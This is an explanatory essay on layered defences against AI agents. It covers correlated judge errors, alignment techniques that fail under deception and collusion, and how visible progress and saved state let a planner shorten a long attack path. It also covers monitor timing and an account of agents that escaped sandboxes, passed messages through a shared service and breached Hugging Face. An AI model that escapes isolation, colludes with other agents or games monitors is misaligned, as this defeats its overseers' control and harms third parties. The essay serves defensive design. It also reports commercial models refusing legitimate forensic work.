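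Larger panels also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test.

The planner and the judge may also fail together if they are similar. A coding agent may produce a flaw because its training data made that kind of code look normal, and a reviewer trained on similar data may accept it. Ghanem points out that a common standard for independent checking requires the checker to have separate technical methods, management and funding. Two organisations can meet all three requirements while using the same model.

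Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses the builder's flaws more often, the builder and reviewer tend to fail together. This comparison would be a more useful test of GitHub's coding agent and AI reviewer than the reviewer's overall accuracy. Ghanem also hypothesizes that models fail together across building, defending and testing, but says nobody has yet directly measured this for all three. Goel and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

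Ghanem notes that a person who sees a model's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check on it. A second reviewer, human or artificial, should probably reach a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

The same concern applies to techniques for training an AI system to behave well. These act on the planner instead of lengthening the path, but developers also combine them in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique may not provide safety:

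- Developers are unwilling to accept the cost of the technique, such as a less capable system.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- The system learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Several AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow harmful task makes the system behave badly more generally.
- Judging whether work is good is nearly as hard as doing it.
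- The system learns the wrong lesson from its safety training and behaves dangerously in new situations.

Three of the techniques are relatively easy to add to current training methods. They train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI system, or on answers from a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai find that all three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, including sudden advances in capability and early deception. Combining them may therefore give much less protection than three independent techniques would.

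Debate and representation engineering have more complementary weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers identify and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Dung and Mai think that debate could expose a deceptive system where representation engineering might not, while representation engineering is less vulnerable to collusion. The only clear weakness the two techniques share is that safety training may generalise badly.

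The other two techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, avoid many of the failure modes but would be expensive. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and uses the results to train a more capable system. Dung and Mai judge that only Scientist AI, of the seven techniques, doesn't depend on how safety training generalises.

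Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and some of its details are inconsistent. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, while their text allows that it may be prone to both. They also don't estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail under it, so their results can't be used to calculate a joint miss rate. The analysis is more useful for deciding which combinations to study, because it draws attention to techniques that are less reliable individually but fail for different reasons.

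### When another layer reduces safety

The calculations so far assume that adding a layer leaves the others unchanged. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, challenged this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that extra guards can make nuclear sites less secure. An additional safeguard can introduce a common fault that defeats the whole system. People may also become less careful because they expect someone else to catch a problem, and organisations may take greater risks because they feel better protected.

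Adding a second reviewer can make review worse if both reviewers become less careful. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10% of dangerous changes. Two equally careful, independent reviewers would together miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and starts missing 40%, together they miss 16%, more than the original reviewer missed alone. The second reviewer makes things worse whenever both miss more than about 32%, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 10%.

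New guards may also be disloyal. If each has a 1% chance of helping an intruder and any one of them can open the gate, the risk rises from 1% with one guard to about 5% with five. Requiring several guards to open the gate together reduces this risk, but it doesn't make them more attentive.

Whether people slacken depends on how much they know about the other layers and who will be held responsible for a mistake, so Sagan's argument doesn't show that redundancy usually fails. An automatic rule works the same way when a judge comes after it, although its developers may put less effort into maintaining it. To find out whether an added reviewer helps, an organisation has to test the reviewers together, because their records from working alone come from different conditions.

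OscarD raises a different objection, that several weak layers may be a poor use of money against an intelligent adversary. A capable enough attacker can look for the weak point in each layer and may get past any number of them with little extra effort. For example, adding ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs would not stop a government that can exploit unknown flaws. OscarD would prefer one very secure layer in such a case. More layers also make a system harder to understand and can interact in ways that create new weaknesses.

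Chris Leong, commenting on the essay, compares weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank. The comparison works if the limiting factor is skill, because then only the hardest obstacle matters. But if the limiting factor is time or money, the obstacles add up. Ten safeguards that each take 3 hours to get past lengthen a path as much as one that takes 30 hours, provided that the work on one doesn't help with the next.

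Another commenter, zeshen, objects that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one may not be completely effective, not as an excuse for weak barriers. OscarD replies that resources are limited, so defenders still have to choose between strengthening a layer and adding another. The essay acknowledges that successive improvements to one layer often bring smaller gains, and that even a convincing argument for a layer's safety may contain an unnoticed mistake.

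The possibility of such a mistake can make a modest second layer valuable. Suppose a strong layer misses 0.1% of attempts if its designers are right, but there is a 2% chance they have made a mistake and it misses everything. Its overall miss rate is then about 2.1%, nearly all of it due to the possible mistake. Improving the layer so that it misses 0.01% when it works would hardly change this figure. Adding a second layer that misses 20% of attempts would reduce it to about 0.4%, as long as the attempts that get through the first layer are no harder than average for the second to catch and the same mistake doesn't affect both.

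## When a long route can be solved one step at a time

Ten safeguards that each take 3 hours to get past add 30 hours to a path if the planner can deal with them one at a time. If the planner can't tell whether it has got past any of them until it has got past all ten, the possibilities multiply instead of adding up, and the search may take far longer. A long path therefore gives less protection when the planner can see its progress and keep it.

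Suppose a planner has b choices at each of d steps, and only one of the bᵈ possible sequences works. With 10 choices at each of 12 steps, there are a trillion sequences, and a planner that tried them blindly would go through half of them on average. Each extra step would make the search ten times as long. *The Time Complexity of A∗ with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces* (Dinh, Dinh and colleagues, 2012) points out that a search with no information about how close it is to the goal generally needs on the order of bᵈ trials.

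Now suppose that the planner can confirm its progress every three steps. Each group of three has 1,000 possible sequences and there are four groups, so at most 4,000 trials are enough. If the planner can confirm its progress every s steps, the most trials it needs is

(d/s) × bˢ

| Progress confirmed | Most trials needed |
|---|---|
| After every step | 120 |
| Every 3 steps | 4,000 |
| Every 6 steps | 2,000,000 |
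| Only at the end | 1,000,000,000,000 |

If an attacker can confirm their progress every three steps, a defender who adds three more steps adds only 1,000 trials to the search, whereas without that confirmation the added steps multiply the search by 1,000.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar needs only 500, although the safe has as many dials and settings as before.

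### A PIN that routers checked in two parts

The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, introduced Wi-Fi Protected Setup in 2007 to make it easier to connect devices to a home network. One option let a device join if its user entered the router's eight-digit PIN. The last digit was a checksum calculated from the other seven, which left ten million possible PINs.

Viehböck (2011), in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, showed that routers checked the PIN in two parts, and that an attacker could tell from the router's reply which part was wrong. The first part had 10,000 possibilities and the second had 1,000, so 11,000 tries were always enough. At 1.3 seconds per try, trying all ten million possible PINs would have taken about 150 days, but 11,000 tries took less than four hours.

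According to the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), many routers reportedly had no limit on failed tries. Viehböck calculated that locking WPS for an hour after every five tries would raise the maximum time needed to guess the PIN to about 92 days. If the routers had checked the whole PIN at once, the maximum under the same limit would have been nearly 230 years.

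Such limits can also harm the router's owner. On one router Viehböck tested, the feature stopped working for hours after somewhere between 2 and 150 failed tries, which he considered a bug. Another manufacturer told the CERT Coordination Center that it would lock the feature after ten failures until the owner reset it. This stops the guessing, but it lets anyone within range disable the feature by entering ten wrong PINs.

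### Retrying a step or starting again

The planner in these examples fails only because it chooses a wrong action. The right action can also fail by chance, for instance when a filter stops most but not all harmful requests. If a path has ten steps that each work half the time, and the planner can retry a failed step without starting over, it needs two tries per step on average, or 20 for the whole path.

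If any failure sends the planner back to the start, the path takes 2,046 tries on average. Write Eₙ for the average number of tries needed to complete n steps in a row, and p for the chance that a step works. The planner has to complete n − 1 steps and then try the last one, and it has to go through all this 1/p times on average before the last step works. So

Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1) / p

With E₀ = 0 and p = 1/2, the values are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, up to 2,046 for ten steps. If the planner can save its progress once, after the fifth step, it must complete two runs of five steps, which take an average of 62 tries each. Saving once therefore reduces the average total from 2,046 tries to 124.

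Simon makes the same point with two imaginary watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, then joins these into larger units, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption while either man adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. The formula gives a ratio of about 2,000. Simon's estimate is higher because he counts only about five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and take ten.

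Starting again is a much smaller burden for a planner that rarely fails:

| Chance that each step works | Average tries, retrying in place | Average tries, starting again |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2,046 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 41.6 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 10.6 |

Resets will lose most of their benefit to a defender as planners become more reliable, unless a failure also leads somebody to notice and end the attempt.

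### Finding a path and carrying it out

Resets hinder a planner much less in finding a path than in carrying it out, because a planner that remembers what worked can repeat it. Suppose that on the 12-step path with progress confirmed every three steps, every wrong sequence sends the planner back to the start. Before each trial in the second group, it has to repeat the three steps it already knows, and later groups require more repetition. The search takes up to 30,000 single steps instead of 12,000, but still only 4,000 trials. Hiding the signs of progress would raise the number of trials to a trillion.

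An estimate in expert hours should count the time to find a path separately from the time to carry it out. If finding it takes F hours and carrying it out takes C hours, using it m times takes F + mC hours. If someone spends 100 hours finding a path that takes 2 hours to carry out, everyone who hears about it needs only 2 hours. A defender who still counts it as a 102-hour path will greatly overestimate the margin.

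If the planner has a copy of the software that enforces a safeguard, it can also search on that copy, where it can fail any number of times without a lock-out or reset. Limits on the real system then protect only what the planner has to learn from that system, such as the PIN of one particular router.

Many agents can divide a search, though this helps little if the search is blind. Dividing a trillion sequences among 1,000 agents still leaves each with a billion. When progress is visible, ten agents can divide the 1,000 sequences in each group and tell one another which one works. Each agent then makes at most 100 trials per group, or 400 in total. If they don't share what they find, only the agent that completes the first group can go on to the second, and it may have to make 3,100 trials in total.

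A limit on failed attempts per account would not slow such a group much, because each agent could use up its own allowance. The limit has to cover all attempts on the same target. But then anyone who makes enough failed attempts can lock out the legitimate users, as with the router.

### Subgoals that undo one another

A planner can solve a problem piece by piece only if it can keep the pieces it has finished. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serialisable if there is an order in which the planner never has to undo a subgoal it has achieved to reach the rest. The dials of the clicking safe are serialisable in any order. Subgoals for Rubik's Cube such as putting each small cube in its place are not serialisable, because placing the later cubes generally means moving some that are already right.

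The full Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions. Korf estimated that a computer trying a million twists a second would take 700,000 years on average to solve it blindly. To look for a measure of progress, he calculated how far each position was from the solution on a smaller version with about 3.7 million positions, then compared these distances with four plausible measures, such as the number of small cubes in the right place. None of the measures correlated positively with being close to the solution, and the positions that looked nearest were farther away than average. Even a planner that can see the whole cube therefore can't use these measures to tell whether it is getting closer.

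People solve the cube anyway, and so did Korf's program, using macro-operators. These are stored sequences of moves that disturb the finished part, then restore it and complete one more subgoal. The program needed a separate set for each subgoal, so the total number of macro-operators is the sum of the sizes of the sets, while the number of positions is the product of those sizes. Learning them all took about as long as solving a single cube without them. The solutions could be longer than necessary, by a factor of at most the number of subgoals.

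Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) had already built a robot planner that could save a solution in general form and use it as a single action in later plans. Safeguards whose subgoals undo one another may therefore give strong protection the first time a planner encounters them but little after that. If many companies install the same set of safeguards, a solution found in one long search could be reused against all of them.

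Even so, such safeguards can defeat a planner that commits too early. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) explains that fixing the order of subgoals speeds up a backward search from the goal but may prevent it from finding any plan. The planner can avoid this by going back to try other ways of achieving each subgoal, which takes more time.

Designers can sometimes create this sort of conflict deliberately. Once an agent has read untrusted content, Meta's rule lets it either access private data or communicate with the outside during that session, but not both unless a person or another reliable check approves. Leaking private data requires both, so the rule removes the unapproved path through that session instead of just lengthening it.

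### How a planner shortens its own search

Planners can sometimes work without clear signs of progress by using a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance, to try the most promising actions first. Researchers often describe the benefit of a heuristic as a lower effective branching factor, the number of choices per step that would make a blind search equally long.

Dinh and colleagues studied A∗, a standard search method that adds the cost so far to the estimated cost of the rest. Suppose the estimates are never too high and never too low by more than a fraction δ of the true distance. If few other solutions are nearly as short as the best one, the effective branching factor falls from b to bᵟ. With ten choices per step and estimates up to 50% too low, δ is 0.5 and the factor falls from 10 to about 3.2, so the 12-step search needs on the order of a million trials instead of a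 trillion.

Korf and Reid concluded in 1998 that heuristics reduce the effective depth of a search, not its branching factor. Dinh and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on an assumption that fails when heuristics are accurate. The disagreement matters to a defender considering adding three steps. Those steps still make the search 1,000 times larger if the heuristic only takes a fixed number of steps off the depth, but only about 32 times larger if it halves the exponent, as in the example.

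Korf's experiments with the cube show that accurate estimates can be hard to find, and Dinh and colleagues make a similar point about sliding-tile puzzles. They also warn that when very many solutions are nearly as short as the best one, A∗ may examine almost as many possibilities as a blind search, however accurate the heuristic is. This probably doesn't help a defender much, since an attacker can accept any route that works.

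Some problems with long solutions are easy to solve even without a heuristic. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, analyse a search that continues from a state only if the state makes some combination of up to k facts true for the first time. If N facts describe the system, the search explores at most about Nᵏ states, however long the plan is. A problem's width is roughly the smallest k for which this search is guaranteed to find the shortest plan.

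The examples involve stacking blocks. To clear a block, the planner has to move away every block above it, which may take hundreds of steps, but the width is only 1. Putting one chosen block on another has a width of at most 2. No fixed width is enough for arbitrary arrangements of blocks. With 200 facts, the search explores up to 200 states at width 1, 40,000 at width 2 and 8 million at width 3, so greater width adds much more work than a longer plan does.

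Bonet and Geffner report that many standard test problems are narrow when the goal is a single fact, and that planners can often divide a larger goal into a series of narrow problems. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* presents a planner that makes this division itself and is competitive with planners that use heuristics. Defenders therefore can't assume that a planner needs to be given the intermediate goals. However, these planners start with a complete description of what every action does, while someone attacking a real system usually has to discover much of that first.

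A planner that knows exactly what the goal looks like can also search backwards from it. Korf used a related technique to halve the depth of his search for macro-operators. In the 12-step example, a forward search and a backward search that meet in the middle each need to try at most a million sequences, the same total as if the planner could confirm its progress halfway.

### Rules against partial progress

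Simon attributes a problem solver's ability to choose well to feedback on what it has tried and earlier experience with similar problems. Designers can reduce the feedback but can do little about the experience, and a language model already has a good deal of it from training.

The most effective measure is to require several conditions to hold at the same time. Two codes with 1,000 possibilities each take at most 2,000 tries to guess if the system checks them separately, but up to a million if it accepts or rejects them as a pair. Or suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve a harmful request 10% of the time, and each decision is independent. A planner that can collect the approvals one by one needs 30 requests on average. If all three reviewers have to approve in the same round, and any refusal cancels the other approvals, it needs an average of 1,000 rounds.

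This delays honest users, because three reviewers who are each available 95% of the time are all available at once only 86% of the time. It also makes faults harder to find, since engineers can't check one condition at a time on the live system. They need a separate test system, which the planner must not have access to.

The layers should also not reveal which of them refused a request. Every refusal should have the same wording and arrive after the same delay, or the planner may be able to tell the layers apart. But identical refusals leave honest users unable to tell whether to correct a typing error, ask for permission or report a fault. They also hinder coding agents, which rely on informative error messages to do ordinary work. It may therefore be better to hide the reasons only for refusals by safeguards and leave other errors visible.

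Support staff need to know the reasons, so the system can record them in a log that only staff can read and give the user a reference number to quote. But anyone who gets into the log gets all the signals that the replies hide, so the log needs at least as much protection as the safeguards do.

Resetting the state after a failure means removing everything the attempt gained, including files it left behind and approvals for requests it has not finished. Resets add little work for honest users if they seldom fail. Someone who completes 99% of steps at the first try needs about 5% more tries for a ten-step job, though a user with an unreliable connection could lose a lot of work. A reset can also destroy the evidence engineers need to find a fault, so the system should first save a copy where the planner can't reach it.

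Making credentials expire takes away some of the access a planner has gained, even when no safeguard has detected a failure. But a planner that remembers how it got the first credential may be able to get another quickly.

Changing the secret makes some of that knowledge useless. If the routers had chosen a new random PIN after every failed try, learning half of one PIN would not have helped an attacker guess the next, and the attack would have taken ten million tries on average. But the owner could no longer have read the PIN from a label on the router and would have needed a screen or some other way to see it.

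Credential expiry interrupts long jobs, and honest users may have to ask for access again halfway through. It also causes faults that appear only when a credential expires at a particular moment. Engineers may struggle to reproduce these faults, but recording when each credential was due to expire and which step was using it can help.

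## Detection and response: when a longer route buys time

A planner that loses its progress or credentials can start again as long as nobody notices. Someone who notices may be able to stop the attempt if enough of the path remains for them to act in time. A longer path can therefore help even when the planner can complete every step.

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have worked on this basis for decades. In *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, Purvis (2013) interviews Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a textbook on physical protection. Her principle is that a system should be likely to detect an intruder and should then delay them long enough for guards to respond. She adds that "delay without detection is not effective", since an intruder can take as long as they need to get past a fence that nobody is watching. *UFC 4-021-02NF*, a set of US military design criteria, requires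 guards to respond to a detected intrusion in less time than the intruder needs to do damage.

Harold Bennett of Sandia Laboratories made the principle into a calculation simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, named it the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. It gives the probability that guards interrupt a particular sequence of actions in time. *EASI Model*, an appendix to Garcia's textbook, sets out the case with one sensor, which amounts to

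probability of interruption = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A)

P(D) is the chance that the sensor detects the intruder, P(C) is the chance that the alarm reaches the guards, and P(R|A) is the chance that the guards then have enough time to respond.

### The last useful alarm

Suppose an AI agent needs five steps and a total of 120 minutes to copy private data out of a company's network. A monitor checks each step as it ends, and the company needs 45 minutes after an alarm to cut the agent off.

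| Step | Minutes | Minutes left afterwards | Chance of an alarm | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 20% | Yes |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 30% | Yes |
| 3 | 20 | 55 | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | 15 | 40 | 90% | No |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 90% | No |

An alarm has to sound by minute 75, which is 45 minutes before the end. Tsvetkov, who proposes a way to simulate attacks on nuclear facilities, calls this sort of limit the critical detection point. The alarm at the end of step 3, at minute 65, is the last one that helps, because the alarm at the end of step 4 comes five minutes too late.

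If the alarms are independent, the monitor detects 99.7% of all attempts, but it detects only 72% (1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5) in time. A company that relied on the 99.7% figure would badly overestimate its protection.

Where a delay is added also matters. Making step 1 ten minutes longer lengthens the path to 130 minutes, but the company still catches 72% of attempts in time because the agent has as much time left after each alarm as before. Adding the ten minutes to step 5 instead leaves 50 minutes after step 4's alarm, and the company catches 97% of attempts in time. Responding ten minutes faster has the same effect. It usually makes sense to put the best sensors early on the path and the longest delays late.

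All this assumes that every alarm gets through. If all alarms travel over one channel that works 90% of the time, the 72% falls to 65%, and extra sensors can never raise it above 90%. The times are also only estimates. If the response time and the time left each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the company responds in time to 68% of alarms at step 3 and 41% of those at step 4. The critical detection point is therefore less sharp than it looks in the table.

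### Time-based security

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set out a similar approach for computer networks. Schwartau states its condition as

protection time > detection time + reaction time

Protection time is measured from the start of the attack, so subtracting the detection time from both sides gives Garcia's condition. His example is a jewellery shop where detecting a robbery and getting the police there takes 121 seconds. If the window gives no protection, the robbers have 121 seconds in the shop before the police arrive. If it held for more than 121 seconds, the police would arrive before the robbers got through.

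Schwartau measures the risk to a network by its exposure time, the time an intruder has to do damage without interference. He considers protection impossible to measure, so he recommends relying on it less by detecting and reacting to intrusions faster. The advice suits AI agents, since one unknown flaw can reduce a safeguard's protection time to almost nothing. All these times are measured in elapsed time rather than expert hours, because agents can work much faster than the people who respond to them.

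Reaction time can vary widely with the time of day. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane and flew it to Geneva, where he landed shortly after 6 a.m. Air traffic controllers knew about the hijacking before he landed, but the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8.

### The chance of getting through unnoticed

An agent that fails at a step and tries again gives the defenders another chance to notice it. Suppose that each try at a step succeeds with probability p. When a try fails, the defenders catch the failure and end the whole attempt with probability d. Otherwise the planner tries the step again. If s is the chance that it eventually completes the step, then

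s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)s

because it either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and is back where it was. Solving for s, and raising the result to the power n for a path of n steps, gives

chance of completing the path = (p / (p + (1 − p)d))ⁿ

For a path of ten steps, the results are as follows.

| Chance that each try works | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 16% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
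| 90% | 100% | 80% | 58% | 35% |
| 99% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Without detection, the planner always gets through eventually and only needs the extra tries calculated earlier. Catching one failure in five is enough to stop most attempts by a planner that fails half the time.

The benefit shrinks quickly as the planner improves, because it makes fewer mistakes to catch. With d at 0.5, holding a planner to a 1.7% chance of success takes 10 steps if each try works half the time, about 75 if it works 90% of the time, and about 805 if it works 99% of the time. Few real systems could require 805 separate steps and still be usable.

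The formula assumes that successful steps raise no alarm. Defenders can make some of them do so by watching for actions that no honest user would take, such as opening a decoy file. If they catch each successful step with probability a, the chance of completing each step is multiplied by 1 − a. When a is 10%, a route of about 37 steps holds the 99% planner's chance of finishing to 1.7%, which would otherwise take 805 steps. Against a planner that seldom fails, defenders should therefore put much more effort into recognising harmful successes than into counting errors.

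The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose a monitor catches every failure by half of all planners and none by the other half, because they work in unfamiliar ways. It catches 50% of failures on average, but a planner that fails half the time has about a 50% chance of completing the ten steps, compared with 1.7% under independence. This is another case of correlated misses, in which one monitor misses the same thing at every step.

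Finally, d includes the response, so a flagged attempt counts toward d only if staff stop it in time. If a monitor flags 80% of failures but staff stop only half of the flagged attempts, d is 0.4.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents under test got past the network isolation meant to keep them off the internet, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with the dates.

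| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test but advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage. Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and they shut it down and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
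| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | A further alert leads staff to begin stopping the runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion. |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen an agent leaving messages for other agents in late May, and had also seen unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled the alert on 5 July did not know about the messages or their significance. They repaired a damaged service, and the tests started again two days later.

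Staff had enough time to respond. On 19 July, they stopped the first runs about five and a half hours after the alert. At that speed, an alert as late as 23:00 UTC on 10 July would have let them act before the first confirmed breach of Hugging Face, at 04:38 the next morning. By then the agents had been back on the internet for almost three days. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach, since the runs that led to it started on 7 July or later, but it could have prompted a closer look at what the agents were doing.

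Bennett listed assessment as a separate function from detection. On 27 June the tool detected something and the staff correctly identified its source, but they misjudged how serious it was. The monitors best suited to judging seriousness read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They were running on many of OpenAI's other systems but not on these tests.

During the five-and-a-half-hour delay on 19 July, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of connected machines. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, but the company has not said whether this affected its response.

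Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* describes several days in which Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous attempts and nobody reacted. In the formula, d was zero for those attempts, so the agents could keep trying without consequence. According to Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test*, Hugging Face's software did later combine several ambiguous signals into a clear sign of an attack, but it did not rate the alert as urgent, so it never called the staff on duty. Kaspersky and Anzenna both sell security products, but their accounts agree that the weakness was in the response to detection.

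The intrusion spread over a weekend. Anzenna reports that at one point an agent gained full control of two clusters within one second. No human team can respond that fast, so any useful alarm had to come before that step. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face's investigators used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models at first refused to help because the records contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators switched to an openly available model on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready, since finding one during an attack delays the response.

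### What the agents shared

OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work alone, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). But the sandboxes all relied on one internal service to install software, and many used the same credential for it. Unlike the sandboxes, the service could reach the internet. The service was a common cause of failure, because compromising it undermined the isolation of every sandbox that used it.

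The service also let the agents communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential after 5 July, but this did not prevent the communication. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the service was never designed to keep its users' activity separate, and an agent could leave a message with only the permissions needed to install software.

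Catching an agent is worth far less if the next agent can continue its work, as the detection formula shows. On the ten-step path with p and d both at 0.5, an isolated agent has a 1.7% chance of finishing, so it would take about 58 agents, on average, for one to succeed. If each agent records its progress where the next one can find it, the defenders catch an average of half an agent per step, or five over the whole path, and the sixth finishes.

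Defenders therefore have to stop the whole group and remove what it has stored. Rebuilding the service on 5 July erased the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave them. The model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents were already using the service in unintended ways. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it, and clearing the service could not undo any such effect. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

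### OpenAI's lessons and containment plan

OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, spread across prevention, detection and limiting the damage, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It expects agents to combine weaknesses that look minor on their own, and to attack the controls themselves. It recommends testing the controls continually, because ordinary system changes can accidentally open gaps.

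OpenAI argues that a group of agents facing independent controls must get past all of them at the same time. That is true only if the agents can't keep their progress, and in this incident they could.

The containment plan addresses the shared service most directly. OpenAI is putting risky code in stricter sandboxes and isolating the network at two separate layers, the sandbox and the cluster. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, and technical controls should keep a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes still need. If these changes work as described, a planner that takes over such a service will still need to defeat at least one more control, and the attempt will give monitors another chance to notice.

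OpenAI is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that trigger an alarm, and automatic tests of whether the controls still work. It has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation, and the most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. New tools should let them stop every run of a given type at once.

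OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the record of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. With that much warning, even the slow response of 19 July would have been fast enough. But OpenAI had studied the incident closely by then, and a monitor will probably do better on a case its designers know than on a new one.

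A separate incident in September is more persuasive because it was not a replay. Business Today reports that a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration mistake. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's plan, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt whether better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's plan also includes changes to how it trains its models.

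### False alarms

A sensitive monitor can produce more alarms than people can review. Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor flags 99% of the harmful runs and 1% of the others. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a day along with about 10 real ones. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take more than 250 hours.

Suppose a slower and more careful reviewer checks the flagged runs first. If it passes on 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones, staff get about 29 alarms a day, of which 9 are real, and can review them in a little over seven hours. The combined system catches 94% of harmful runs instead of 99%, and each alarm reaches a person somewhat later.

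OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered detection system. Cases pass from probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity to a model that reviews what the agent did, then to further automated investigation and finally to a person. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes are set to allow some false alarms so that they miss less, and the later stages use more computing power on fewer cases.

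Adding one of these stages can only lower the share of harmful runs that reach a person, because an alarm is lost if any one stage wrongly dismisses it. Blocking layers differ in that a harmful request has to get past all of them. OpenAI partly makes up for the lost alarms by sending a random 5% of the activity that the probes classify as safe to the next stage. This recovers few of the missed cases, but it lets the company estimate how many there are. OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs straight to the reviewing model, skipping the probes.

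Checking less often also reduces the number of alarms but slows detection. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for those training runs and for its internal coding agents. OpenAI's August plan aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something, then gave them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If every stage took its full allowance, 90 minutes could pass before anyone had to pause the agent. The response to the September incident was much faster, but a designer who wants to rely on these limits still needs a route that takes at least 90 more minutes after the first visible sign of trouble.

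### Who may stop a run

An alarm achieves little if the person who receives it can't act on it or is reluctant to. Stopping a large training run wastes expensive work and annoys colleagues, and if the alarm was false, everyone will know who made the mistake. If the alarm was real, the decision may still look unnecessary because stopping prevented the harm. Responders therefore have reasons to wait for proof even when waiting is the worse choice.

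The threshold for pausing a run should depend on the cost of an unnecessary pause and the cost of letting a real intrusion continue. If these are $50,000 and $10 million, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 0.5%, so a responder should pause the run even if 99 alarms in 100 turn out to be false.

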